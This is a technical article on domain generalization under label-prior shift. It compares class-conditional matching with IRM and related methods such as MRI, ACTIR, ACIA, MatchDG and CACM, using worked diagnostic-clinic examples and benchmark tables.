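The difference in age changes both the class prior and the link between brightness and disease, but not the test's error rates. Class-conditional matching therefore keeps the test and rejects brightness.

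Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal structure fit their model. Each family implies a different condition for a representation that the spurious factors do not affect. In the table, "sound features" are the part of $X$ that $Z$ does not affect.

| Structure | Main causal links | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | $U$ → label → sound features | Eye disease from a retinal photograph | $\Phi(X)\perp E\mid Y$ |
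| Confounded outcome | Sound features → label ← $U$ | Whether readers find a review helpful | $\Phi(X)\perp E$ |
| Confounded descendant | $U$ → sound features → label | Disease from tests that reflect its causes and its effects | $Y\perp E\mid\Phi(X)$ |

The conditions follow from how the environment, which acts only through $U$, can affect the sound features. In the anticausal structure, it affects them only through the label. So once the diagnosis is known, knowing the clinic adds no information about the damage to the blood vessels.

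In the confounded-outcome structure, $U$ does not affect the sound features, so their overall distribution is the same everywhere. Holding the label fixed would make their distribution differ between sites. For example, if one site's readers are hard to please, the reviews they call helpful will be better than the ones that easily pleased readers call helpful.

The confounded-descendant structure is the case that suits IRM, because the environment changes how common the causes are, but the label depends on them in the same way in every environment.

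In the anticausal structure, $U$ must affect $Y$, so a change in $P_e(U)$ will usually shift the label prior too.

The theorem guarantees that a sound representation meets the condition for its structure, but a spurious feature may meet it too if its distribution within each class happens to be the same in every training environment. Brightness, for example, would pass if both clinics had the same mix of ages. Wang and Veitch also leave open how often real differences between environments fit their model.

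### Counterfactual invariance

Let $X(z)$ be the features a case would have had if the spurious factors had taken the value $z$. A function $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* if the spurious factors do not affect its output, that is, if $f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$ for all $z$ and $z'$. For example, a count of the damaged blood vessels in an eye is counterfactually invariant if it would be the same under any lighting.

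Victor Veitch and three co-authors introduced this idea in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). They assume the data include a record of the spurious factor $Z$, such as the lighting level of each photograph, and they need only one environment. In an anticausal problem, a counterfactually invariant function satisfies $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$. Wang and Veitch replace $Z$ with the environment $E$, so they don't have to measure or even identify the spurious factors, but they need data from several environments.

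Observed data cannot establish counterfactual invariance. One reason, given in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, is that counterfactual invariance is defined for individual cases, while independence is a property of distributions. For example, suppose we flip a fair coin for each photograph and set $f$ to 1 for heads in bright light or tails in dim light, and to 0 otherwise. Half of the photographs have $f=1$ under either lighting, so $f$ is independent of the lighting, but switching the light would change $f$ for every photograph. Another reason is that the data may lack some values of $Z$, or the causal model may omit a common cause of $Z$ and $X$.

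If someone can simulate the spurious factors, training can enforce counterfactual invariance directly. For the retinal photographs, this would mean artificially brightening and darkening each one and requiring $\Phi$ to be the same for every version. Wang and Veitch prove that this yields the best counterfactually invariant predictor, whatever the causal structure, if the alterations cover every value of $Z$ and change nothing else. These conditions are hard to meet. Changing a bird's colour may change its species, and networks sometimes memorize the particular alterations they see in training.

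### Why overall matching is no substitute

Many methods require $\Phi(X)\perp E$ without conditioning on the label. This requirement can be enforced without labels from the new environment, but it forces errors under label-prior shift.

In the original IRM paper's example of this, mentioned earlier, class 1 makes up 50% of one environment and 90% of the other. Overall matching requires a classifier to predict class 1 equally often in both. If the classifier is perfect in the first environment, it predicts class 1 for half of the examples in each. In the second environment, at least 40% of the examples then belong to class 1 but receive the wrong prediction. The other 60% can all be right, so the maximum accuracy there is 60%. Accuracy there is also at least 40%, so the 20% maximum given in the paper is too low. Even 60% is poor, since always predicting class 1 would score 90%.

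More generally, if the classifier predicts class 1 for a share $q$ of examples in both environments, its error rate in environment $e$ is at least $|q-\pi_e|$. The two error rates therefore add up to at least $|\pi_e-\pi_{e'}|$, which is 0.4 here.

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, restate a bound by Zhao and colleagues that also covers approximate matching. For environments $P$ and $Q$ with error rates $\varepsilon_P$ and $\varepsilon_Q$,

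$$\varepsilon_P+\varepsilon_Q\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big[d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_Y,Q_Y)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_\Phi,Q_\Phi)\big]^2,$$

where $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The bound assumes that the labels differ at least as much as the representations do. It is much looser than the count above: with exact matching and shares of 50% and 90%, it guarantees a summed error of less than 0.1.

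Overall matching can also favour spurious features. In the two-clinic example, 55% of tests are positive at one clinic and 27% at the other, so the test fails overall matching. Now suppose a worn camera blurs 38% of the photographs at the 10% clinic, at random, and none at the other. About 55% of patients at each clinic now have the feature "positive test or blurred photograph", so it passes. At the 10% clinic, a patient with this feature has a 17% chance of being ill, compared with 33% for a patient with a positive test. Wang and Veitch warn that enforcing the wrong condition may increase dependence on the spurious factors.

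Requiring both kinds of matching doesn't help. Luo and Ren prove that no representation satisfies both under label-prior shift if the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. With two classes, the proof takes one line. If the distributions $p_1$ and $p_0$ of $\Phi(X)$ within the classes are the same in both environments, then

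$$P_e(\Phi(X)=h)-P_{e'}(\Phi(X)=h)=(\pi_e-\pi_{e'})\,\big(p_1(h)-p_0(h)\big).$$

When the class priors differ, the left side is zero for every $h$ only if $p_1=p_0$, in which case the representation carries no information about the label. For a positive test, the difference is $0.4\times0.7=0.28$, which is the gap between 55% and 27%.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2020) call the weaker, achievable property *generalized label shift*. A representation satisfies it if $P(\Phi(X)\mid Y)$ is the same in both environments. Ordinary label shift requires this of the raw features. They also bound the change in a classifier's error rate between environments. In the version that Luo and Ren report, if the class-conditional distributions match exactly, the bound is twice the highest error rate within any class, multiplied by the total variation distance between the class priors. For the diagnostic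 test, this is $2\times0.2\times0.4=0.16$. The test is wrong for 15% of patients at one clinic and 19% at the other, so the actual change is 0.04.

Luo and Ren also argue that class-conditional matching is necessary for IRM, but their theorem assumes that the class shares differ between environments at least as much as the representations do. The risk-factor example violates this assumption because the share of people who are ill differs less between environments (45% and 17%) than the share who have the factor (50% and 10%). The IRM condition holds there without class-conditional matching, so their argument does not extend to causal problems.

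### How to train for it

Class-conditional matching needs labelled examples from every training environment. One training step works as follows.

1. Draw a batch with examples of every class from every environment, in equal numbers if possible. A random batch of 100 patients from the 10% clinic would include only about ten ill ones.
2. Compute $\Phi(x)$ for each example.
3. For each class and each pair of environments, measure the discrepancy $D$ between the two sets of representations.
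4. Add up the discrepancies, multiply the sum by a weight $\lambda$, and add the prediction loss.
5. Adjust $\Phi$ and the classifier $w$ to lower the total.

The full objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\sum_y\sum_{e<e'}D\big(P_e(\Phi(X)\mid Y=y),\;P_{e'}(\Phi(X)\mid Y=y)\big).$$

A common choice for $D$ is the squared maximum mean discrepancy. It uses a *kernel* $k$, a function that measures how similar two representations are:

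$$D=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from one environment, $b$ and $b'$ are draws from the other, and all four belong to the same class. If $k(a,b)$ is the product $ab$, then $D$ is the squared difference between the two means. A Gaussian kernel can detect any difference between the distributions, given enough data. In the two-clinic example with the product kernel, $D$ is zero for the test in both classes, while for brightness it is 0.09 among ill patients and 0.18 among healthy ones.

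Small batches add noise. With ten ill patients from each clinic, the squared difference between the two observed sensitivities averages 0.018, even though the true sensitivities are equal. Leaving out each example's comparison with itself removes this bias but not the random variation.

The alternative to a kernel is an adversary, a second network trained to predict the environment from $\Phi(x)$ and the class, while $\Phi$ is trained to prevent accurate prediction. *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach. The adversary has to distinguish environments within each class, since otherwise training matches the overall distribution of features instead.

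The prediction loss has to stay in the objective because matching alone does not favor representations that keep useful information. A constant representation has zero discrepancy, and so does a random number drawn independently of the input. With some kernels, including the product kernel, the network can also lower the penalty without changing its predictions by shrinking $\Phi$ and enlarging the weights of $w$. Fixing the scale of $\Phi$ prevents this.

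The class prior built into the classifier's probabilities depends on how the prediction loss weights the classes, not on matching. So, as with rebalancing, someone has to correct those probabilities for the clinic where the model will run.

### Where the idea came from

Class-conditional matching is older than IRM. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2013) considered changes in the class prior and in the class-conditional distributions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) looked for components of the features whose distribution within each class stays the same across environments. Both papers concern domain adaptation, where the method can use data from the environment in which the model will run. Li and colleagues applied the idea to domain generalization, where no data from that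 environment is available for training.

These methods predate the theory of when to use them, and benchmarks have sometimes left them out. Wang and Veitch point out that many tasks in WILDS, a 2021 collection of real-world shifts, are anticausal, but its evaluation included no method that enforces $\Phi(X)\perp E\mid Y$. When Tachet des Combes and colleagues compared the two kinds of matching, class-conditional matching was consistently better, which Wang and Veitch attribute to the anticausal tasks in that comparison.

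### MRI: matching the average output

Dongsung Huh and Avinash Baidya propose a simpler objective in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*. IRM keeps the average label at each output the same across environments. Their method, MRI (for "Mirror Reflected IRM"), keeps the average output in each class the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_e[o\mid Y=y]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[o\mid Y=y],$$

where $o$ is the predictor's output. This is class-conditional matching with a product kernel on a single number. It ignores differences in the spread or shape of the outputs.

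The practical form, MRI-v1, codes the classes as $-1$ and $+1$ and imposes one equation for each pair of environments:

$$\mathbb{E}_e[oY]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[oY].$$

For a linear predictor, this equation is linear in the weights, which avoids some of IRMv1's false solutions. Huh and Baidya illustrate this with a regression in which the label and two features are directions on a circle. The stable feature equals the label 75% of the time and is random otherwise. The spurious feature equals the label with probability $p_e$, which is 1 in one training environment, 0.8 in the other and 0 in the test. With weights $w_i$ on the stable feature and $w_s$ on the spurious one, MRI-v1 requires $0.75\,w_i+p_e w_s$ to be the same for both values of $p_e$, so $w_s$ must be zero. The IRMv1 gradient is zero when

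$$w_i^2+w_s^2+1.5\,w_iw_s\,p_e-0.75\,w_i-w_s\,p_e=0.$$

At $w_i=2/3$, the two terms with $p_e$ cancel, and $w_s\approx0.24$ solves the equation in every environment. This false solution has a training loss of 0.29, compared with 0.44 for the correct predictor, so IRMv1 favours it. Its loss rises to 0.50 in the test environment, while the correct predictor's stays at 0.44.

The shortcut in MRI-v1 depends on equal class priors. Take the predictor that is correct at the 50% clinic, with outputs of 1.504 after a positive test and −2.079 after a negative one. Its average output is 1.146 for ill patients and −1.362 for healthy ones at both clinics, so it satisfies the full MRI condition. But

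$$\mathbb{E}_e[oY]=\pi_e(1.146)+(1-\pi_e)(1.362),$$

which is 1.25 at the 50% clinic and 1.34 at the 10% clinic. MRI-v1 therefore penalizes this predictor, although it relies only on the sound feature.

Worse, the equation can now require a spurious feature. With the test result and the brightness of the photograph coded as $\pm1$, the average of test result times label is 0.70 at the 50% clinic and 0.62 at the 10% clinic. The average of brightness times label is 0.23 at the 50% clinic and 0.51 at the 10% clinic. For a linear predictor without an intercept, the two sides can balance only if the weight on brightness is about 0.29 times the weight on the test. An intercept could absorb the difference, but then the constraint would no longer force the weight on brightness to zero.

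Huh and Baidya say that MRI requires the same label distribution in all environments. When the priors differ, one can match $\mathbb{E}_e[o\mid Y=y]$ separately for each class, or rebalance the classes in each environment before applying MRI-v1.

The experiments tested MRI-v1 on the original Colored MNIST, a variant with less label noise, and a new set of images in which wave patterns stand for shape and texture. The class shares were constant in all three. The table gives log loss and accuracy in the test environment. "Penalty" means adding the squared violation to the loss, and "Lagrangian" means also keeping a running total of the violations, which allows a moderate penalty weight. The oracle is ERM trained on data in which the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

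| Method | Colored MNIST: loss / accuracy | Less noisy variant: loss / accuracy | Shape and texture: loss / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.24 / 0.94 | 0.47 / 0.86 |
| ERM | 1.44 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 1.16 / 0.50 |
| IRMv1, penalty | 0.69 / 0.23 | 0.69 / 0.52 | 0.69 / 0.52 |
| IRMv1, Lagrangian | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.47 / 0.91 | 0.51 / 0.77 |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.40 / 0.86 | 0.46 / 0.85 |
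| MRI-v1, Lagrangian | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.29 / 0.90 | 0.47 / 0.86 |

With the penalty scheme, IRMv1 often ended at the predictor that always outputs zero, whose log loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. With the Lagrangian scheme, IRMv1 was slightly more accurate than MRI-v1 on both versions of Colored MNIST, but its loss was also higher. Accuracy does not fully measure reliance on colour, because a linear predictor that gives shape more weight than colour makes the same yes-or-no decisions as one that ignores colour, but is too confident when colour is misleading.

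The digit in the less noisy variant is described as agreeing with the label 90% of the time, so a predictor that ignores colour should be at most 90% accurate. But the oracle reached 94%, which suggests that the labels were less noisy than described.

The results on photographs were weak. Huh and Baidya used two classes each from VLCS, which combines four photo collections, and Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife pictures from different locations. MRI-v1 had an accuracy of 71% on VLCS and 36% on Terra Incognita, compared with 75% and 39% for ERM, although its loss was lower on both. Huh and Baidya attribute the lack of improvement to environments that overlap too little. Differences in class shares between environments may also have contributed, since the method assumes there are none.

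### ACTIR: learning the unstable part as well

Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, start from the same hidden-confounder model but do not discard the unstable features. Their method, ACTIR, learns a stable predictor $g(X)$ and a set of unstable features $h(X)$, and combines them differently in each environment:

$$f^e(X)=g(X)+M^e\,h(X).$$

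The linear map $M^e$ is specific to environment $e$. In a new environment, $g$ can make predictions immediately, and a few labelled examples can then show how to use the unstable features there.

To separate the two parts, ACTIR uses the fact that in the anticausal structure $g(X)\perp h(X)\mid Y$. In the two-clinic example, test result and brightness are related overall, because both are related to illness, but they are independent among ill patients and among healthy ones. This holds only if the stable part of the features does not affect the unstable part. Conditional independence is hard to measure, so Jiang and Veitch penalize the size of

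$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,\big(h(X)-\mathbb{E}[h(X)\mid Y]\big)\big],$$

which is the average covariance of the two parts within the classes. It can be zero without independence, for instance when a positive covariance in one class offsets a negative one in the other.

The training objective averages two prediction losses, one for $g$ alone and one for $f^e$. Each $M^e$ should minimize the loss in its own environment plus the covariance penalty. As in IRMv1, a penalty on the squared gradient replaces this inner optimization. The environments help distinguish $g$ from $h$ because only the contribution of $h$ may vary between them.

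The form of $f^e$ also suits label-prior shift. A change in the class prior adds a constant to every log-odds, and $M^e$ can supply that constant if $h$ includes a unit with a fixed value. The predictor $g$ alone has no such correction.

The table shows accuracy in new environments before any adaptation. The PACS and VLCS figures are averages over four tests, each holding out one collection of images. MAML trains a network to adapt quickly.

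| Data | Class shares across environments | ERM | IRM | MAML | ACTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit synthetic data | Equal | 10.0 | 74.9 | 17.1 | 74.8 |
| Colored MNIST | Equal | 28.2 | 60.0 | 22.2 | 70.3 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours, by hospital) | Equal | 70.8 | 71.6 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | Equal after resampling | 78.0 | 78.3 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | Unequal | 75.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 76.5 |

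VLCS is the only experiment with different class priors, and ACTIR was on average 0.9 points more accurate than ERM there. It gained 2.4 and 1.5 points on two of the collections and lost 0.1 and 0.2 on the others. MAML's average accuracy was about the same as ACTIR's. Jiang and Veitch take the result as evidence that ACTIR still works reasonably well with unbalanced classes. The result is weak evidence about label-prior shift, because the collections also differ in how people gathered the photographs, and the comparison includes no method that enforces class-conditional matching.

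The advantage is clearer after adaptation. With ten labelled examples from the new environment, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 89.3% on the two-bit data and from 70.3% to 85.3% on Colored MNIST. IRM's accuracy barely changed because it had discarded the spurious feature, which becomes useful again once a model can learn from the new labels that the feature's association with the class has reversed. The Colored MNIST scores benefited from tuning on a validation environment where colour agreed with the label only 20% of the time, close to the 10% in the test environment.

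Jiang and Veitch also give a case where ACTIR fails. A stable bit determines the label up to noise and also directly alters the unstable bit, so the two bits are no longer independent within each class. ACTIR scored 43.5% there, compared with 69.6% for IRM and 11.6% for ERM.

### A measure-theoretic version and recent work

Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, propose ACIA, a method that learns two levels of representation. The lower level captures how both the label and the environment shape the features. The upper level is meant to keep only features that satisfy $\Phi(X)\perp E\mid Y$. ACIA represents interventions as changes to conditional probabilities, so it also covers imperfect interventions, which weaken a variable's dependence on its causes without removing it. Training minimizes the loss in the worst environment plus two penalties,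 one for dependence on the environment and one for inconsistency with the assumed causal structure.

In simplified notation, the environment penalty for two environments is

$$R_1=\Big\|\sum_y\mu(y)\,\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi(X)\mid Y=y]-\sum_y\mu(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{e'}[\Phi(X)\mid Y=y]\Big\|,$$

where $\mu$ is a class distribution shared by the environments. Sharing $\mu$ removes the effect of different class priors. But the formula averages over the classes before it compares environments, so opposite changes in two classes cancel. In the original Colored MNIST, the share of red images goes from 80% to 90% in one class and from 20% to 10% in the other. The average is 50% both times, so $R_1$ is zero for colour. The accompanying text describes a comparison for every label, which would avoid this problem, so the code may differ from the printed formula.

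Behnam and Wang report that ACIA is more accurate than ten other methods on all four of their datasets, but its 99.2% on Colored MNIST is not comparable with results on the original task, where the ceiling is about 75%. In their version, the labels are the digits 0 to 9, without noise, and colour indicates only whether the digit is likely to be even or odd. A network that classifies digits by shape could reach a similar score, and the comparison doesn't include ERM.

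On Camelyon17, ACIA scored 84.4% according to their table and 87.0% according to their text. The best competing method scored 65.5%. ACTIR scored 60.5% and IRM 52.0%, well below the 77.7% and 71.6% that Jiang and Veitch report for the same dataset, so differences in training or in the choice of hospitals may explain part of ACIA's lead.

According to one of their theorems, the loss in a new environment can exceed the worst training loss only by a sampling error. They correctly note in the proof that, under class-conditional matching, the expected losses differ only because of the class priors. But the bound then holds in general only if the new class prior is a mixture of the training priors. In the two-clinic example, the ERM predictor's higher training loss is 0.47, at the clinic where 50% of patients are ill. At a clinic where 80% are ill, its loss would be 0.59, although the test's error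 rates are the same.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) addresses the case where the causal structure is unknown, so it is unclear which of the incompatible conditions to enforce.

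## Where matching within classes goes wrong, and how it shows

Class-conditional matching keeps a sound feature only if the feature has the same distribution within each class in every environment. This condition fails when the features cause the label. It may also fail in an anticausal problem, for instance if patients with the disease are sicker at one hospital than at another. Matching can also keep a spurious feature if its within-class distributions happen to agree across the training environments.

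### When the features cause the label

Arjovsky and colleagues argue in an appendix that class-conditional matching almost surely rejects every useful representation in a typical causal problem. In their set-up, a discrete feature $X$ takes $n$ values, a fixed rule assigns a label of 0 or 1 to each value, and noise flips the label with a fixed probability. Only $P(X)$ differs between environments, so $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in all of them and the raw feature satisfies the IRM condition.

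A representation of such a feature can do no more than merge some of its values into groups. Take any grouping with at least two groups, and write $v(x)$ for $P(Y=1\mid x)$. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of the groups within class 1 is

$$P_e(\Phi(X)=h\mid Y=1)=\frac{\sum_{x\in h}v(x)\,P_e(x)}{\sum_{x}v(x)\,P_e(x)}.$$

Matching requires this fraction to be equal in two environments for every group, even though $P_e(x)$ differs between the environments. The formula in the appendix has an extra factor, but the conclusion does not depend on it.

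The risk factor from the section on diagnosis shows how rarely that happens. If a share $q$ of people have the factor, and 80% of people with it and 10% of people without it are ill, then the share of ill people who have the factor is $0.8q/(0.8q+0.1(1-q))$. This rises with $q$, so two environments match only if $q$ is the same in both. Each possible pair of shares is a point in a square, and the pairs that match form the diagonal. The diagonal has measure zero, meaning that it has no area and a point chosen at random in the square has probability zero of landing on it. With more values of $X$, the square becomes a space of higher dimension and the diagonal becomes a thin surface in it. The number of possible groupings is finite, so all these surfaces together still have no volume, and only a constant representation is sure to match.

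The argument depends on the noise, because without it a representation that recovers the label exactly would match in every environment. The same exception applies to the conflict between the two conditions.

Matching rejects sound features when $P(Y\mid X)$ is fixed and $P(X)$ changes, whereas IRM rejects them when $P(X\mid Y)$ is fixed and the class prior changes. Matching can fail in a causal problem even when the class shares are constant. Suppose a risk score has three levels, with an 80%, 50% and 20% chance of illness. In one town 40% of people have the high score, 20% the middle one and 40% the low one, and in another town the shares are 10%, 80% and 10%. Half the people are ill in both towns, but 64% of the ill have a high score in the first and 16% in the second, so matching rejects the score, while IRM keeps it.

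"Almost surely" also refers to exact equality, and a small shift produces a small penalty. For example, if 50% of people have the risk factor in one environment and 45% in the other, then 88.9% of ill people have it in the first and 86.7% in the second.

This failure shows up as worse prediction in every training environment as the penalty weight $\lambda$ rises, because the penalty removes information that was sound in all of them. The remedy is to return to the tests of causal direction and, if they point to a causal problem, to use IRM without class weights.

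Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, find that IRM performs poorly on limited data when the distribution of the sound features varies. They also show that methods requiring equal average losses can fail with any amount of data. In the risk-factor example, the correct predictor has an average log loss of 0.41 in the first environment and 0.34 in the second, because people with the factor are harder to predict and the first environment has more of them. Requiring equal losses would therefore reject the correct predictor. They instead weight each example by how common its sound features are in the other environment, which gives the correct predictor a weighted loss of 0.17 in both. For linear regression, they prove that equal weighted losses exclude spurious features, given more environments than spurious dimensions and no degenerate coincidences among them. However,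 the method has to learn the sound features and their distribution at the same time.

### When the mix within a class differs

Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones, and is negative for 80% of healthy people. At one hospital 80% of ill patients have severe disease, and at another 20% do. The test's sensitivity is $0.8\cdot0.95+0.2\cdot0.70=0.90$ at the first and $0.2\cdot0.95+0.8\cdot0.70=0.75$ at the second. The test therefore fails class-conditional matching, even though the disease affects it in the same way at both hospitals.

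Rebalancing does not fix the problem, because class weights equalize the share of patients who are ill but don't change the share of severe cases among them. Even with half the patients ill at both hospitals, a patient who tests negative has an 11% chance of being ill at the first and a 24% chance at the second.

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, and it is common. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence. The paper also cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in people with higher pressure.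 Two clinics that treat different proportions of these groups will measure different accuracy for the same test. The assumption that $P(X\mid Y)$ is fixed for the sound features therefore holds only approximately in much of medicine, and the approximation is sometimes poor.

The damage depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$. For the two hospitals with half their patients ill, suppose the penalty is on the squared difference between the hospitals' average outputs (in log-odds) for ill patients. Without the penalty, the best single predictor gives an 80% chance of illness after a positive test and 18% after a negative one. At $\lambda=10$, it gives 57% and 43%. Patients stay in the same order and a threshold of one half still classifies them the same way, so accuracy stays the same while the log loss rises.

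If the data record severity, the simplest remedy is to match within mild and severe cases separately, since their detection rates (70% and 95%) are the same at both hospitals, though this leaves smaller groups to compare.

### Matching objects instead of classes

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, take this subdivision to its limit. They object to class-conditional matching partly because it can accept an unsound feature, which is worse than losing a sound one. In their example, the label is 1 when a hidden quantity $x_c$ is at least zero. The model sees $x_1=x_c+\alpha$ and $x_2=\alpha$. The offset $\alpha$ is 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 0 in the test environment. In class 1, $x_c$ is spread evenly from 1 to 3 in the first environment and from 0 to 2 in the second. In class 0, it runs from −2 to 0 and from −3 to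 −1. The offsets exactly cancel these differences, so the unsound feature $x_1$ runs from 2 to 4 in class 1 and from −1 to 1 in class 0 in both training environments.

The feature $x_1$ therefore meets the matching condition, and a cut-off of 1.5 classifies all the training data correctly. In the test environment, where $x_c$ runs from −2 to 0 in one class and from 0 to 2 in the other, the same cut-off identifies only a quarter of class 1, and accuracy is 62.5%. The difference $x_1-x_2$ recovers $x_c$ and classifies every example correctly, but it fails the matching condition. The example is weaker evidence against matching in particular than it seems. Because $x_1$ separates the classes perfectly in training, it also satisfies the IRM condition, and ERM does not penalize it either.

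Mahajan and colleagues propose matching *objects*, meaning sets of inputs that share the same sound features, such as photographs of one person from several angles. The penalty is the average distance between representations of the same object in different environments. In the severity example, this would mean running the same patients' samples at both hospitals and requiring the same representation for each pair. The penalty then doesn't depend on how many severe cases each hospital normally sees.

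Data rarely come in such pairs. Their algorithm MatchDG looks for approximate ones in two phases:

1. Pair each example at random with an example of the same class from another environment.
2. Train a representation that brings paired examples closer together and pushes examples of different classes apart.
3. At regular intervals, pair each example again with its nearest neighbour of the same class, and continue until the pairs settle.
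4. Train the classifier with the distance between the final pairs as a penalty.

This relies on an assumption that examples of the same class have more similar sound features than examples of different classes.

The main experiment uses rotated images of digits and clothing. Each rotation is an environment, and the test rotations are 0° and 90°. The last column uses the true pairs, which are two rotations of the same original image.

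| Data and training rotations | ERM | IRM | Random same-class pairs | MatchDG | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, five angles from 15° to 75° | 93.0 | 92.8 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| Digits, 30° and 45° | 59.7 | 59.5 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 80.4 |
| Clothing, five angles from 15° to 75° | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 80.9 | 81.6 |
| Clothing, 30° and 45° | 26.1 | 26.6 | 26.9 | 33.0 | 41.8 |

Good pairs help most when there are few environments. MatchDG found the true partner for 29% of digits and 18% of clothing images. But every rotation contains the same original images, so the mix within each class is constant. These results therefore do not test the remedy for a varying mix.

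Results on chest X-rays were uneven. The task was to detect pneumonia in images from three collections, and all the healthy images in training had been shifted downwards. With one collection as the test, ERM scored 55.1%, MatchDG 58.2%, and a hybrid that added known pairs (each image and an altered copy of it) 64.3%. With another, MatchDG (59.0%) and the hybrid (60.6%) both scored below ERM (60.9%) and IRM (63.3%). On the third, MatchDG was level with ERM, and the hybrid was about four points better. Known pairs helped more than guessed ones, which is a reason to collect some. A few hundred samples that two hospitals both process would be enough.

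A penalty on the distance between paired representations also doesn't fade the way the IRM penalty does (see the section on rebalancing). Mahajan and colleagues observed that this distance stays well above zero even after the network fits all its training labels.

### Several shifts at once

Photographs from two hospitals may differ in lighting, camera angle and the patients they show, and each difference can relate to the disease differently. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) treats each such difference as an attribute $A$ whose value is known for every training example. It derives the independence conditions that the sound features satisfy, which depend on why the attribute and the label are associated. The table lists the conditions that still hold when the sound features also vary between environments.

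| Relation of attribute to label | Example | Valid if the features cause the label | Valid if the label causes the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Staining of tissue slides | $\Phi(X)\perp A\mid E$ and $\Phi(X)\perp A\mid Y,E$ | $\Phi(X)\perp A\mid E$ and $\Phi(X)\perp A\mid Y,E$ |
| The label causes the attribute | Words like "not" in sentences written to contradict another | $\Phi(X)\perp A\mid Y,E$ | $\Phi(X)\perp A\mid Y,E$ |
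| A common cause | Region of a satellite image | $\Phi(X)\perp A\mid E$ | $\Phi(X)\perp A\mid Y,E$ |
| Selection into the data by both | Patients admitted for either of two reasons | $\Phi(X)\perp A\mid Y,E$ | $\Phi(X)\perp A\mid Y,E$ |

No condition appears in every row of the third column. Kaur and colleagues conclude that any algorithm with one fixed condition must fail on some dataset, which would help explain why methods that win on one benchmark lose on another. But in the last column, which comes from their appendix on anticausal problems, $\Phi(X)\perp A\mid Y,E$ is valid in every row, so someone who is sure that the label causes the features, and who has recorded the attributes, can use that single condition.

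That condition also works in the severity example. It compares bright and dim photographs of ill patients *within* one hospital, where both groups contain the same proportion of severe cases if lighting does not depend on severity. Class-conditional matching instead compares ill patients across hospitals.

Their method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), derives the penalties from a causal graph. The user states how each attribute relates to the label or supplies the whole graph. For each attribute, the algorithm looks for recorded variables that, when held fixed, make the sound features independent of that attribute. It then adds a maximum mean discrepancy penalty to the prediction loss for each of these independence conditions. A statistical test can show whether an attribute is unrelated to the label, but data generally cannot distinguish the other three relations, so choosing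 among them requires knowledge of how the data arose.

The test combined Colored MNIST with rotation. It kept the original task's colour associations and label noise, so a model that ignores colour can still reach at most 75% accuracy. The digits were rotated by 15° and 60° in training and by 90° in the test. C-MMD matches environments within each class.

| Method | Colour shifts | Rotation shifts | Both shift |
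|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| C-MMD | 29.4 | 62.3 | 32.2 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

CACM is far ahead on colour, no better than the other methods on rotation, and barely above guessing when both shift. It also received the colour of every training image, while the other methods received only the environment. In a separate synthetic test, the other methods could use the attribute to define their environments. CACM reached 89.3% and the best of the others 75.0%, so the extra information does not account for the whole gap.

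Colour violates class-conditional matching, so C-MMD should reject it. It probably fails to do so in part because the penalty is small. When environments differ only slightly, matching across them penalizes a spurious feature weakly, even if the environments are sufficient in theory to detect it. The colour rule from the first section, with outputs of ±1.73, has an average output in class 1 of 1.39 in one training environment and 1.04 in the other, a squared difference of 0.12. CACM compares red and green images of the same class, where the squared difference is 12, so at the same $\lambda$ it penalizes the colour rule about a hundred times as heavily.

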